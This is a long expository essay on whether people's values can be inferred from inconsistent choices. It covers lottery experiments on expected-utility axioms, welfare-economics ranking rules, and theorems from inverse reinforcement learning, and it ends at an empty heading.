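| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30. Lottery 1 also offers a 42% chance of €9, compared with 38% for Lottery 2, so Lottery 1 dominates Lottery 2. But someone who takes Lottery 1 has a 20% chance of winning nothing and knowing that they could have had €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might prefer Lottery 2.

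Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the person ended up accepting the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up declining the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fitted either description, about 70% were intentional and 30% were mistakes. Among the participants they could classify, 24% never broke a rule, 24% broke rules only by mistake and 52% broke them only on purpose. More than half of the 237 participants fitted none of these groups, so the 52% amounts to 55 people.

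This looks like the reverse of Nielsen and Rehbeck's result, but much of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck studied revisions only by people who had accepted a rule. When Herweg and colleagues excluded cases in which the person had initially declined the rule, the intentional share of clear violations fell by about 30 percentage points for each rule:

| Rule | Intentional share, everyone | Intentional share, only people who first accepted the rule |
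|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 45% | 13% |
| Transitivity | 73% | 43% |
| Consistency | 75% | 45% |
| Branch independence | 91% | 63% |

The two figures measure different things. Researchers should include people who decline the standard axioms when measuring how many people accept them. But a person who never wanted to follow a rule has no conflict to resolve when they break it. It makes more sense to look at those who accepted the rule when studying what people do when their choices conflict with their own principles. These people were about as likely to correct violations of transitivity and consistency as to defend them.

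"Intentional" may also be too strong a word. In about 71% of the intentional violations, the person had declined the rule at the start and didn't change their mind. They may have objected to the rule, or they may have agreed with it and preferred to make their own choices. Nielsen and Rehbeck, who ran the experiment, point out that a person who expects to follow a rule anyway has little reason to let it determine their choices.

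### Why people leave their choices unchanged

Bayle and colleagues suggest that people often fail to recognise violations of complicated rules. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, participants most often left violations uncorrected for dominance, independence and branch independence, which all involve mixing lotteries. A failure to recognise violations explains the result for dominance particularly well. Participants accepted this rule most often but were least likely to return to it after breaking it, and it would be strange for so many people to accept that they should choose the better lottery and still want the worse one.

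Another result from Bonn supports this explanation. Herweg and colleagues gave 112 other participants the same lotteries, but listed each lottery's prizes in increasing order and didn't show what both lotteries would pay on the same draw. In the main experiment, 52% of people violated dominance at least once, but nobody did with the simpler lists. Regret could account for part of the difference, since the simpler lists hid what people could have won by choosing the other lottery. But the lists also made it much easier to see which lottery was better.

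For independence, it seems more likely that some people reject the rule. Humphrey and Kruse explained it using the exact choices participants had just made, and many still preferred Allais's answer. Participants also corrected many violations in the opposite direction, for which nobody had given a reason. This suggests that at least some understood the argument and objected to what it implied about a sure prize. Others may have kept their choices because they didn't follow the explanation.

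The presentation may also steer people in either direction. Nielsen and Rehbeck told people that their choices were inconsistent with a rule, which might sound like criticism, whereas Herweg and colleagues displayed the lotteries in a way that emphasised regret. But the simpler lists didn't make violations of the other three rules look any less intentional, so the emphasis on regret can't explain the whole result. Herweg and colleagues changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the missing control rules mattered. Their version of consistency was also more demanding, since it required people to treat two lotteries as equivalent if they offered the same chances of the same prizes on different draws.

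Other experimenters have let people reconsider their earlier choices without naming a rule those choices should follow. According to Herweg and colleagues, people generally become more consistent with expected utility theory when they do this. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball showed people where their answers to different versions of a question about retirement savings conflicted, without stating the axiom behind the comparison. On average, people revised their answers towards consistency with the independence axiom. People can therefore move somewhat towards the axioms without being told to obey them, though the researchers still decided which answers ought to match.

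### Agreeing with someone else's rule

A person who revises a choice to fit a rule shows that they prefer the rule to that choice, at least for the moment, but not that they would have thought of the rule themselves or preferred it to other sensible rules. The control rules don't test this, because they are absurd opposites of the axioms, and almost any rule looks attractive next to its absurd opposite. A fairer test would include a competing rule such as "avoid options that you might badly regret". Nielsen and Rehbeck suggest including rules that are close to the axioms but involve a real trade-off between them.

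Participants also accepted these rules for small money lotteries and might not accept them elsewhere. For example, Erna takes an apple when there is also an orange, but politely leaves the last piece of fruit. If we consider only the fruit, her choices break independence of irrelevant alternatives. She would probably accept that rule in an experiment about lotteries and still not want to change how she chooses fruit.

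A person may sincerely accept a rule without learning from it what they want. Someone who picked black when offered three lotteries and grey when offered two can become consistent by picking black both times or grey both times. Both answers satisfy the rule, but one favours a bigger prize and the other a better chance of winning. Like the candidate with three contracts, they have to decide which preference to give up, and that decision is better evidence of what they care about than their acceptance of the rule. Nielsen and Rehbeck did not design their experiment to test whether people became more cautious when they revised their choices.

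Philosophers describe a process called reflective equilibrium, in which people repeatedly adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together. In these experiments, people could change their principles or their choices, but they usually had one chance to resolve each conflict and did everything in a single session. We don't know whether they would have made the same corrections a week later. We would have better reason to think they had learned something about themselves if their corrected choices lasted and they applied the same principle to new lotteries.

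Researchers could also ask people for their own principles. Mongin describes how some of Allais's followers did this in the 1970s, with experiments designed to bring out the reasons for people's choices. Someone who says that they could never forgive themselves for losing a guaranteed million has named a principle that is not among the six rules. They may have made it up on the spot, as people did when they explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. But unlike a remark about a face, this principle is something researchers can test, because the person should also turn down other gambles that put a guaranteed prize at risk.

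## Rules in welfare economics for ranking options from inconsistent choices

A government considering a tax on sugary drinks can't interview every drinker and let them revise their choices. The economists who advise it mostly have records of what people chose, and they usually assume that people are better off with what they choose. This assumption gives no clear answer when the same person chooses differently under different conditions. Some economists have therefore proposed rules for turning conflicting choices into a ranking of the options. People could also apply these rules to their own past choices.

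### Ranking only where the choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, proposed a very cautious rule that ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, however the choice is presented.

Suppose an office worker orders a snack a week ahead. She chooses cake over an apple if she is hungry when she orders, but the apple if she has just had lunch. Hungry or not, she would choose either one over no snack. The rule ranks both above no snack but doesn't rank them against each other.

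The fixed delivery time matters because Bernheim and Rangel distinguish the features of an option from the conditions under which someone chooses it. Being hungry at four o'clock changes what it is like to eat the cake, so a person who picks cake on hungry afternoons and apples on others is not choosing inconsistently. Being hungry while ordering is only a condition of the choice, like the wording of a menu. Bernheim and Rangel tell the two apart by asking whether a description would still apply if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A car is still red if a friend picks it, but "ordered while I was hungry" no longer describes the cake if a colleague orders it.

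The rule never produces a cycle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, and the person had to choose one of the three. The rankings would rule out B because A is available, C because B is, and A because C is. That would leave nothing to choose, so the three rankings can't all hold.

This helps with the candidate who prefers contract A to B, B to C, and C to A. Suppose they would take A, the full professorship, if the dean offered all three. The rule then ranks A above B and B above C. It doesn't rank A against C, because the candidate takes C when only those two are offered and A when all three are. A is therefore the only contract with no other ranked above it. If the candidate would take C from the three, that contract would be C instead.

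Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no rule can rank more pairs than theirs without sometimes overruling a choice. If a rule ranked cake above the apple, it would imply that the worker chose the worse snack every time she ordered the apple.

The drawback of this caution is that the rule often leaves options unranked. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which students who had just been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it. Other students, who chose between a mug and money, valued the mug at $3.12. If one person had both valuations, the rule would rank the mug above $3 and below $8, but wouldn't rank it against $5.

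A single conflicting choice is also enough to stop the rule from ranking two options. If the worker ordered cake 999 times and the apple once, the rule wouldn't rank them. Bernheim and Rangel considered following the majority of choices, but an experimenter can change the majority by inventing more versions of a question, and people may think most clearly in conditions that seldom occur. They also considered asking people which of their choices to follow, but the answer is itself a choice made under particular conditions. If the worker says after lunch that her after-lunch orders are the ones to trust, it isn't obvious that anyone should believe her.

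Another approach treats a person at different times as if they were different people. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, would score the options from each point of view, with 0 for the worst and 1 for the best, and add up the scores. This always gives a ranking, but it assumes that every point of view counts equally.

### Finding the ranking that needs the fewest swaps

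An economist who wants a complete ranking can look for the one that best fits the person's choices. In *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, Apesteguia and Ballester (2015) measure fit by counting swaps. For each choice, they count the available options that a proposed ranking puts above the chosen one, because each would have to swap places with it for the ranking to explain the choice. They pick the ranking with the lowest total across all choices.

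Suppose someone chooses ten times between each pair of three options. They choose a over b 7 times, b over c 8 times, and c over a 6 times. The ranking a, b, c conflicts with 3 choices of b over a, 2 of c over b and 6 of c over a, so it needs 11 swaps. The other five rankings need more:

| Ranking, best first | Swaps for a and b | Swaps for b and c | Swaps for a and c | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
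| a, b, c | 3 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| b, c, a | 7 | 2 | 4 | 13 |
| b, a, c | 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| c, a, b | 3 | 8 | 4 | 15 |
| a, c, b | 3 | 8 | 6 | 17 |
| c, b, a | 7 | 8 | 4 | 19 |

The winning ranking puts a above c, although the person usually chose c over a. Bernheim and Rangel's rule wouldn't rank any of the three options, because the person chose each one over each of the others at least once.

With more options, the number of swaps also reflects how bad a choice looks. Choosing the worst of ten options takes nine swaps, and choosing the second best takes one. The Houtman-Maks index of consistency counts each as one choice that doesn't fit the ranking.

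The two rules can contradict each other. In a case like one Apesteguia and Ballester discuss, someone makes a hundred choices. They choose x over y 48 times, y over z 48 times, z over x twice, and y from all three twice. The ranking x, y, z requires 4 swaps, and any other ranking requires at least 48. But the person never chose x when z was available, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule puts z above x based on four choices. The other 96 choices are evidence about x and z only if the person's preferences are transitive, and the two choices of z over x are a reason to doubt that.

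### When the best fit is the true ranking

The ranking that best fits someone's choices may not reflect what they value. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that their rule finds a person's true ranking, on the main condition that the person chooses the better of any two available options more often than the worse one.

The reason is that any ranking other than the true one has two neighbouring options in the wrong order. Exchanging them changes the number of swaps only for choices in which the person took one while the other was available. Since the person took the better one more often, the exchange lowers the total. Repeating this eventually leads to the true ranking. Lu and Netzer's *The swaps index for consumer choice* extends the result to people buying goods on a budget, under suitable conditions.

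People meet the condition if their mistakes are random slips, such as pressing the wrong button. The example choices among a, b and c don't meet it, because every possible ranking contradicts the majority choice for at least one pair. That could be due to chance. Someone who would choose a over c 55% of the time in the long run has about a one in four chance of choosing c at least six times out of ten. But if they chose c 600 times out of 1,000, chance would be a poor explanation, and the theorem would give no reason to think that a, b, c was their true ranking.

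Mistakes that people make regularly are a bigger problem. If a smoker buys cigarettes on 340 evenings a year and walks past the shop on the other 25, the rule ranks buying above not buying. That ranking is correct if the smoker is usually right about what is better for them, and wrong if most of the purchases were lapses, so the economist again needs a normative assumption.

### Choices among overlooked options

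Apesteguia and Ballester point out that their rule can also fail when people overlook good options. A shopper might like the yoghurt on the bottom shelf best but notice it on only one visit in five, and so usually buy something else.

Economists have built models of inconsistent choice. In models of limited attention, people have a consistent ranking but choose only among the options they notice. In shortlisting models, they rule out some options by one standard and choose among the rest by another, as someone might rule out expensive flats and then choose the sunniest one left.

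Akgün and Gerasimou (2026) found in *Distilling Models of Bounded-Rational Choice* that such models can fit the same choices in many ways. One of their examples has the same pattern as the candidate's choices, which are A over B, B over C, C over A, and A from all three. Twelve versions of the shortlisting model fit these four choices perfectly, as do 11 versions of one model of limited attention and 6 of another.

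In one of these versions, the candidate ranks A first and C last, but overlooks A when the dean offers only A and C. In another, the candidate ranks B first and A last, but notices only A whenever A and B are both on offer. So A, the full professorship, is the best contract in the first version and the worst in the second. The choices alone can't show which version is right, though a record of which contracts the candidate read might.

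Akgün and Gerasimou also applied the models to two experiments in which people chose from menus of up to four or five options. Most people were perfectly consistent. The models explained the choices of nearly everyone else, and the limited-attention models did best, partly because they also fitted a lot of random behaviour. Thousands of versions of the models often fitted one person's choices when there were four options, and hundreds of thousands when there were five.

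To narrow these down, Akgün and Gerasimou kept the versions closest to ordinary rational choice, for example by assuming that people noticed as many options as possible, but several generally remained. Finding the consistent ranking that best fit people's choices typically gave one answer, but only by treating every choice that didn't fit as a mistake.

### Leaving out choices that look like mistakes

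Bernheim and Rangel's rule ranks more pairs if the economist discards some choices first. They call the remaining choices the welfare-relevant domain. In the snack example, discarding the orders made while hungry puts the apple above cake, and discarding those made after lunch puts cake above the apple. The ranking depends on which choices the economist discards, so the economist needs a good reason for discarding them.

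Bernheim and Rangel find a person's misunderstanding of their options the most convincing reason to disregard a choice. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look only to the left before stepping into the road, although the nearest traffic comes from the right. They think they are choosing to cross safely, and they choose differently once they notice the traffic, so stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit by a car. Bernheim and Rangel define a mistake as a choice that is made with a wrong idea of the options and conflicts with choices made with a correct one.

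They count the cue-triggered drug use in their model of addiction as this kind of mistake, and would look instead at what people arrange in advance.

It is less clear what to do about the snacks, because the worker knows what cake and apples are like, and the hot-cold empathy gap could distort her orders whether or not she has eaten.

### Three tests for improvable choices

In *When Are Decisions Improvable?*, Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026) examined three ways of detecting choices that an economist should discard, using data from more than 4,000 people and 74,000 decisions. They call a choice improvable if someone who had the same information, knew exactly what the chooser cared about and made no errors would have chosen differently.

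In one kind of task, people chose between a sure amount and a chance of $30. For example, they could take $23 or an 80% chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. The sure amount was $1 below the lottery's average in about half of the tasks and $1 above it in the rest, so someone who cared only about averages would have chosen the sure amount about half the time. People chose it about three-quarters of the time.

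The researchers also divided both chances by five, so people chose between a 20% chance of $23 and a 16% chance of $30. This made them choose the safer option about 15 percentage points less often. Like the Allais choices, this pattern violates independence. The researchers wanted to know whether people's caution, and the way it shrank when both options were risky, reflected mistakes or real preferences.

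The researchers gave each lottery a riskless version. Where the lottery offered an 80% chance of $30, the riskless version offered 80% of $30 for certain. People had to work out that this was $24 and therefore better than $23. Each riskless task had one clearly correct answer, so the researchers could see every error.

The three tests gave different verdicts on people's caution:

| Test | Result | What it seems to imply |
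|---|---|---|
| Can people describe the chances and prizes? | They took the sure amount 75% of the time when they described the task correctly and 67% when they didn't | Caution doesn't come from misunderstanding |
| Are people confident in their choice? | They took the safe option in 43% of choices with confidence below 50 out of 100, and in 78% of the others | Taking the risk is the mistake |
| Do people make similar errors in the riskless twins? | They took the "safe" option 64% of the time, compared with 76% in real lotteries | Caution is the mistake |

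The check of understanding is reliable when it finds a problem, but it misses many. People chose the smaller amount in about 11% of the riskless tasks, and in a quarter of these cases they had described both options perfectly. Some may have distrusted their arithmetic and taken the amount they didn't have to calculate. People can make more kinds of mistakes with real lotteries, so the check probably misses even more there.

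Low confidence often didn't indicate a bad decision. Bernheim and colleagues asked 600 other people why they hadn't been fully confident. For half of the lottery choices, the most important reason was that the chosen option was risky. People can doubt that they will win a lottery without doubting their decision to buy a ticket. Reasons that suggested a poor decision, such as not understanding the options, were the most important for only 22% of the lottery choices but for 52% of the choices in riskless tasks. The same confidence score can therefore mean different things in different settings.

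### Risk preferences or complexity

The comparison with riskless tasks is central to a wider dispute. In 2024 the economist Ryan Oprea reported that people made the same seemingly cautious choices in riskless tasks as in lotteries. He attributed these anomalies to the complexity of the options, since the riskless tasks involved no risk to dislike. According to Bernheim and colleagues, he concluded that theories of risk preference built to explain the anomalies shouldn't be used to judge people's welfare.

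In 2025 Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu reanalysed Oprea's data and found that the cautious pattern in riskless tasks came disproportionately from people who had made errors in a comprehension quiz. These people may have thought they were still choosing between lotteries. Oprea replied that people who fail such quizzes tend to be inattentive and take the same shortcuts in every task. He also argued that feedback had cleared up the misunderstandings, because people's answers improved over the four questions.

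The new experiments mostly support the critics. In the main experiment, people who made quiz errors were slightly less cautious with real lotteries, taking the sure amount 71% of the time compared with 77% for everyone else. They should have been more cautious if inattentive people took cautious-looking shortcuts everywhere. Oprea found the opposite difference in his own data, so this point isn't settled. But quiz errors also predicted later misunderstandings, even after people received feedback.

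People's descriptions of the tasks provide more direct evidence. When people described a riskless task as if it were a lottery, they took the "safe" option 71% of the time, compared with 53% when they recognised that there was no risk. In another experiment, which displayed the tasks as Oprea had, clearer instructions and a reminder that there was no risk lowered the share of "safe" choices in riskless tasks from 60% to 53%, while people remained about as cautious with real lotteries.

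Oprea was right that complicated options lead to errors. Even with the reminder, people chose the smaller amount in 27% of the riskless tasks. But these errors hardly favoured the "safe" option, so they don't explain well why people are cautious when the risk is real. People might still regret being so careful over a few dollars if they thought about it. Experiments that let people revise their choices are a better way to test that.

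### The rational agent inside

Infante and colleagues object to any attempt to recover consistent preferences by removing mistakes, which they call "preference purification". They argue that it treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell of moods, habits of attention and other mechanisms that stop the agent from getting what it wants. But economists offer no account of how the agent itself thinks, and assume that its preferences would be consistent. *Looking for a psychology for the inner rational agent* (Sugden, 2015) also calls this agent a "rational true self".

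In the mug experiment, for example, people seem to give more attention to losing a mug than to gaining one, which explains why owners value it more highly. But that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too much or $3.12 is too little. To remove the psychological influence, an economist would have to know how much attention a person ought to give to losing a mug.

Infante and colleagues make a similar criticism of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who imagine a cafeteria where customers tend to take whatever is displayed most prominently. Sunstein and Thaler want the cafeteria's director to help customers make the choices they would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. But a customer with all of these could still want either cake or fruit, and might be drawn to whichever was in front.

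The objection doesn't apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that paying more than necessary for the same electricity is a mistake, because the options have an objective order. The riskless tasks are similar, since $24 is more than $23 whatever mood a person is in.

Apesteguia and Ballester's theorem is vulnerable to the objection because it assumes that a true ranking exists. Bernheim and Rangel's rule is less vulnerable. In *Behavioral Welfare Economics*, written before the objection appeared, Bernheim explains that their approach defines welfare directly in terms of choice, without making assumptions about underlying objectives that may be impossible to check. On this view, economists should respect people's choices because people made them, whether or not the choices reflect something deeper.

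This is a good answer for an economist advising a government, but it doesn't help someone who wants to discover their values. If choices needn't reflect anything deeper, a ranking based on them needn't reveal what the person cares about. Bernheim and colleagues do assume that there is something to know, because they define an improvable choice by reference to what the chooser cares about. But they don't require those concerns to satisfy independence, and they accept that some people's preferences are fuzzy, so their chooser is less perfect than the agent that Infante and colleagues criticise.

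Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who had defended preference purification, also replied in *On the Econ within* (2016). He separated the objection into three claims and questioned each one. The claims are that purified preferences have no psychological basis, that there is little evidence for what they are, and that policies should help people choose instead of satisfying such preferences. In their answer, *‘On the Econ within’*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) acknowledged that Hausman didn't fully endorse the approach they were attacking. One of the three claims can be true while another is false. For example, we have excellent evidence that the visitor stepping into a British road would rather not be hit, even if we know nothing about an inner agent.

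### Opportunity instead of preference

In 2004 Robert Sugden proposed judging economic arrangements by the opportunities they give people, instead of looking for hidden preferences. On this view, having more options is better whatever a person chooses. Collins, in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, describes Sugden's later book as an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, which looks for arrangements that people could each agree to. Under Sugden's approach, a cafeteria should offer both cake and fruit, and the director doesn't need to work out which one customers really want.

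Sugden's approach works however inconsistent people are, but some people want fewer options. Most of the smartphone users who were offered a way to limit their screen time used it, and recovering drinkers stay away from pubs. Sugden could reply that being able to restrict oneself is also an opportunity. But if someone sets a limit in the morning and wants to remove it in the evening, they lose either the opportunity to bind themselves, if they can remove it, or the opportunity to change their mind, if they can't. Counting options doesn't show which loss matters more to them.

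## Theorems on inferring values from behaviour

Economists who rank options from inconsistent choices usually need a premise about which choices are mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that more data can't replace this premise, because an observer can't identify the mistakes from a person's behaviour alone, however much of it they know.

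Their paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what someone wants from what they do. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists use a closely related method and that both fields assume people choose rationally, apart from some apparent randomness. This approach can work well. Researchers inferred travellers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and used the results to improve the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%. But the assumption of rationality suits most drivers, who know roughly how to get where they want to go, better than it suits a smoker who wants to quit but may still smoke every evening.

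### Wants and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person using three things:

- The policy, π, is what the person would do in every situation.
- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person wants it. "Reward" here means what the person wants, not a pleasure they receive.
- The planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy. It contains all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes.

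An explanation of someone's behaviour is a planner p and a reward function R that produce their policy π, so that p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, which is more than any real observer knows.

Their first theorem is that any reward function R fits any policy π, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner p that produces π whatever reward function it receives, so p(R) = π.

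Armstrong and Mindermann call this proof trivial. No human being has such a planner, but ruling it out requires a belief about human beings that the policy alone doesn't support.

Suppose someone always takes cake when they could have fruit. Three simple explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | How the planner chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| They want cake and pursue it perfectly | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the highest reward |
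| They want to avoid cake and fail perfectly | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lowest reward |
| They want nothing and follow a rule | 0 | 0 | Takes cake, whatever the rewards |

Armstrong and Mindermann call such explanations degenerate. Each one just restates the policy, so further observation can't count against it. If the person refuses cake at funerals, the first explanation assigns a reward of 1 to that refusal, and the other two adapt just as easily. All three fit the behaviour no worse than a more sensible explanation, such as that the person likes cake, also cares about their health, and neglects their health when tired.

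This matters to anyone who acts on the person's behalf. Suppose a friend orders dessert for them. The friend's regret is how far the order falls short of the best one, by the person's own reward function. It can be as high as 2, if one dessert has a reward of 1, the other has −1, and the friend orders the wrong one. A friend who doesn't know which is which can toss a coin, which keeps the expected regret to at most 1. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result from Tom Everitt and colleagues. Whatever policy someone follows, there is a reward function for which their regret is at least half of the largest possible regret. This worst case covers reward functions that no human has, so a real friend might do better.

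### Why simplicity doesn't help

When many explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. They show that the degenerate explanations are among the simplest.

Suppose the shortest program for a person's policy is a million bits long, and that it takes at most 50 more bits to turn an explanation into the policy it produces, or to turn the policy into a degenerate explanation. Then every explanation must be at least 999,950 bits long, because otherwise running its planner on its reward function would give a shorter program for the policy. A degenerate explanation needs at most 1,000,050 bits, so even a sensible explanation can be at most 100 bits simpler than the degenerate one.

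A similar argument applies to the opposite of any explanation. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. So an observer who found the sensible explanation would also have another of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and acts against those wants.

These arguments are only partly formal, because the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is written as the single digit 0 and all other explanations are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann prove their results for "reasonable" languages, in which steps such as adding a minus sign take little code, but they leave it to intuition how short that code must be.

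They also argue for the conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible explanation has to specify how biased the person is in every situation, for instance how much more an irrelevant number affects what they would pay for chocolate than for wine. It also depends on judgements about rationality that differ between cultures and people. Arguments can change these judgements, as happened when Slovic and Tversky discussed Allais's choices with their participants.

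A lot depends on this conjecture. A common way to apply Occam's razor is to halve an explanation's probability for every extra bit, so a difference of 20 bits would favour the shorter explanation by about a million to one. The proofs allow the sensible explanation to be shorter by that much. But the conjecture is plausible, because a sensible explanation contains information about the person's mistakes that isn't in the policy.

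Other measures of simplicity don't seem to help. If only the reward function has to be simple, the explanation that the person wants nothing has the simplest one possible. If only the planner has to be simple, the explanation that the person always gets what they want does very well. Requiring both to be about equally complex excludes all three explanations in the table, but still allows a mixture in which the person follows rules in some situations and perfectly pursues what they want in others.

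### The milder problem with rational people

Even a rational person's behaviour doesn't fully determine their reward function. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, explains what remains unknown when people choose better options more often than worse ones, according to a known formula. Give every situation an arbitrary number, called its potential, and change all the rewards as follows:

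new reward = old reward + potential of current situation − discount × average potential of next situation

Suppose the discount is 0.9, home has a potential of 0, and the bakery has a potential of 10. The reward for walking to the bakery changes by 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9. The reward for walking home changes by 10 − 0.9 × 0 = 10, which is worth 9 at the start of the trip because it comes one step later. The changes cancel, so the person behaves as before. An observer can't tell whether they are indifferent to both walks or hate going and love coming back.

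This is the only ambiguity if the observer knows where each action leads and how much the person discounts the future. Specifying the reward of one action in every situation removes it. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, for example, economists specify the cost of a new engine instead of inferring it.

Someone observing a rational person at least learns which action the person prefers in each situation, taking its consequences into account, but Armstrong and Mindermann's observer doesn't learn even this. Observing a rational person in enough different environments can also help determine their rewards, but it may not help when the person could be irrational in unknown ways.

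### Assumptions that restore an answer

One way to infer values from behaviour is to assume particular biases. In 2015 Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman developed methods that infer someone's preferences together with biases such as putting too much weight on the near future. Consider a smoker who pays for a course on quitting but buys cigarettes every evening. An observer who allows only for random mistakes will probably conclude that the smoker wants to smoke, since random mistakes wouldn't happen every evening. But an observer who allows for a bias towards the present can conclude that the smoker wants to quit.

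This works only if the observer assumes the right biases. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that a wrong assumption about how people behave almost always leads to a wrong reward function. In some settings, a tiny error in the assumption can produce an enormous error in the inferred reward function.

Schwarzer and colleagues try to avoid such assumptions by training a program to predict rewards from behaviour, using examples for which they already know the rewards. The people in the examples can be clumsy or consistently wrong, because the program learns which behaviour goes with which goal. If everyone who wanted fruit reached for cake, the program would learn to interpret reaching for cake as a wish for fruit. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred goals from poor demonstrations about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

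The method assumes that someone knows the true rewards in the examples, and that later behaviour comes from the same distribution as the examples. An experimenter can arrange this for a robot task by telling people where to move a block, much as Bernheim and colleagues did with their riskless tasks. Nobody can assign a person a value like this, and people may pursue an assigned goal quite differently from one they care about.

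Another approach allows for people who don't yet know what they like. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the example of someone who tries several kinds of film before finding that they like thrillers most. They consider two assumptions about such a person:

- The person's average regret shrinks towards zero, so they eventually do about as well as if they had known the best option from the start. An observer can then find the best option by guessing that it is whatever the person chose last. But the observer can't in general recover the full reward function, because someone who watches only thrillers doesn't show whether they find comedies nearly as good or can't stand them.
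- The person's estimates of the rewards become accurate, but they keep choosing lesser options some of the time, according to a known formula. The observer can then recover how much they like each option, once someone fixes the total of all the rewards. If the person settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%, the formula turns these shares into differences in reward.

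Both assumptions imply that experience leads people towards what they want. So if someone tries several pastimes and settles on heroin, either assumption implies that they have discovered they like heroin best. Many addicts would disagree, and they could be right, since there is evidence that addiction can make people want a drug more without making them like it more.

De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, suggests inferring some of a person's values from others already known, on the assumption that human values have a rational structure. This would help identify values the person has never had a chance to act on, but the observer would need to know some of the person's values first.

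### Studying one's own behaviour

A smoker who records every cigarette in a diary is in much the same position as the observer in the theorem. The same entries could come from someone who wants to smoke, someone who wants to quit but keeps failing, or someone who lights up after meals without wanting anything. Another ten years of entries wouldn't show which description is right. Everything the smoker says about quitting wouldn't show it either, because talking is also behaviour, and the smoker might mean it or might only want to sound responsible.

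But people know more about themselves than how they behave. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Bob can beat her hand only with one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to have that pair, but he has been betting with great confidence. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and take his confidence as a sign that he has the pair. These motives give opposite rewards to winning the hand but lead to the same decision.

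If Alice were a computer program, someone could read her code to see whether she had estimated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, but they would still have to assume that a variable called "probability of winning" meant what its name suggests. As a human, Alice can try to remember what she was thinking, which gives her an advantage over someone watching her. But people sometimes sincerely give reasons they never had, and she would also have to assume that her memory of a thought shows what she wanted.

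### Shared judgements as the missing premise

People often seem to do what the theorem rules out, by watching a friend and correctly working out what the friend wants. Armstrong answers this objection in *Is my result wrong*. He thinks people use similar mental machinery to interpret each other and themselves. When someone infers that a friend wants to leave a party, and the friend agrees, both rely on shared assumptions that neither learned from the friend's behaviour alone.

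In *Humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong proposes to adopt these assumptions openly, by counting people's judgements about each other's preferences and rationality as evidence. For example, most people agree that someone who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is probably angry, and that drunk people are worse at carrying out long-term plans. Most also agree that someone is making a mistake if an irrelevant number raises what they will pay for a keyboard. If such judgements count as evidence, the explanation in which the cake eater hates cake is poor, because hardly anyone would interpret a person that way.

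In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong argues that the premise is part of the definition of what a person wants, not a fact he has discovered, because observation can't support such a premise. We can only ask whether the definition gives results that seem right to us.

He tries this with the assumption that expressions of regret are sincere. Suppose someone would say they were happy to receive a sword but unhappy to receive an iPhone. The assumption implies that they prefer the sword, but it doesn't rule out that they want the sword, also want to lie about it, and are very bad at lying. Watching whether they try to get the sword helps, especially over many attempts, because the strange explanations then become more complicated. But people also hide their disappointment when a relative gives them a present, so the assumption needs exceptions, which someone has to choose.

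One reader replied to Armstrong that a similar proof would show that computers don't have files, since one can describe everything a computer does without mentioning them. The comparison shows that the theorem gives little reason to doubt that values exist. A computer has files once we say what counts as a file, and nobody thinks this makes files imaginary. But people agree much more about what a file is than about whether a smoker's craving is one of the smoker's values.

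Armstrong accepts that the shared machinery works well only in typical situations and differs somewhat between people. Americans, for example, tend to explain what someone did by the person's character, while Indians give more weight to the circumstances. The research on the true self also suggests that people tend to see someone's real desires as the ones they themselves approve of, so when everyone agrees about what a person wants, they may only be agreeing about what is good. Shared judgements are therefore most convincing about mistakes that nobody would defend, such as paying more because of a social security number. They help less when someone is torn between two ways of living that their friends disagree about.

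### Feelings as evidence about values

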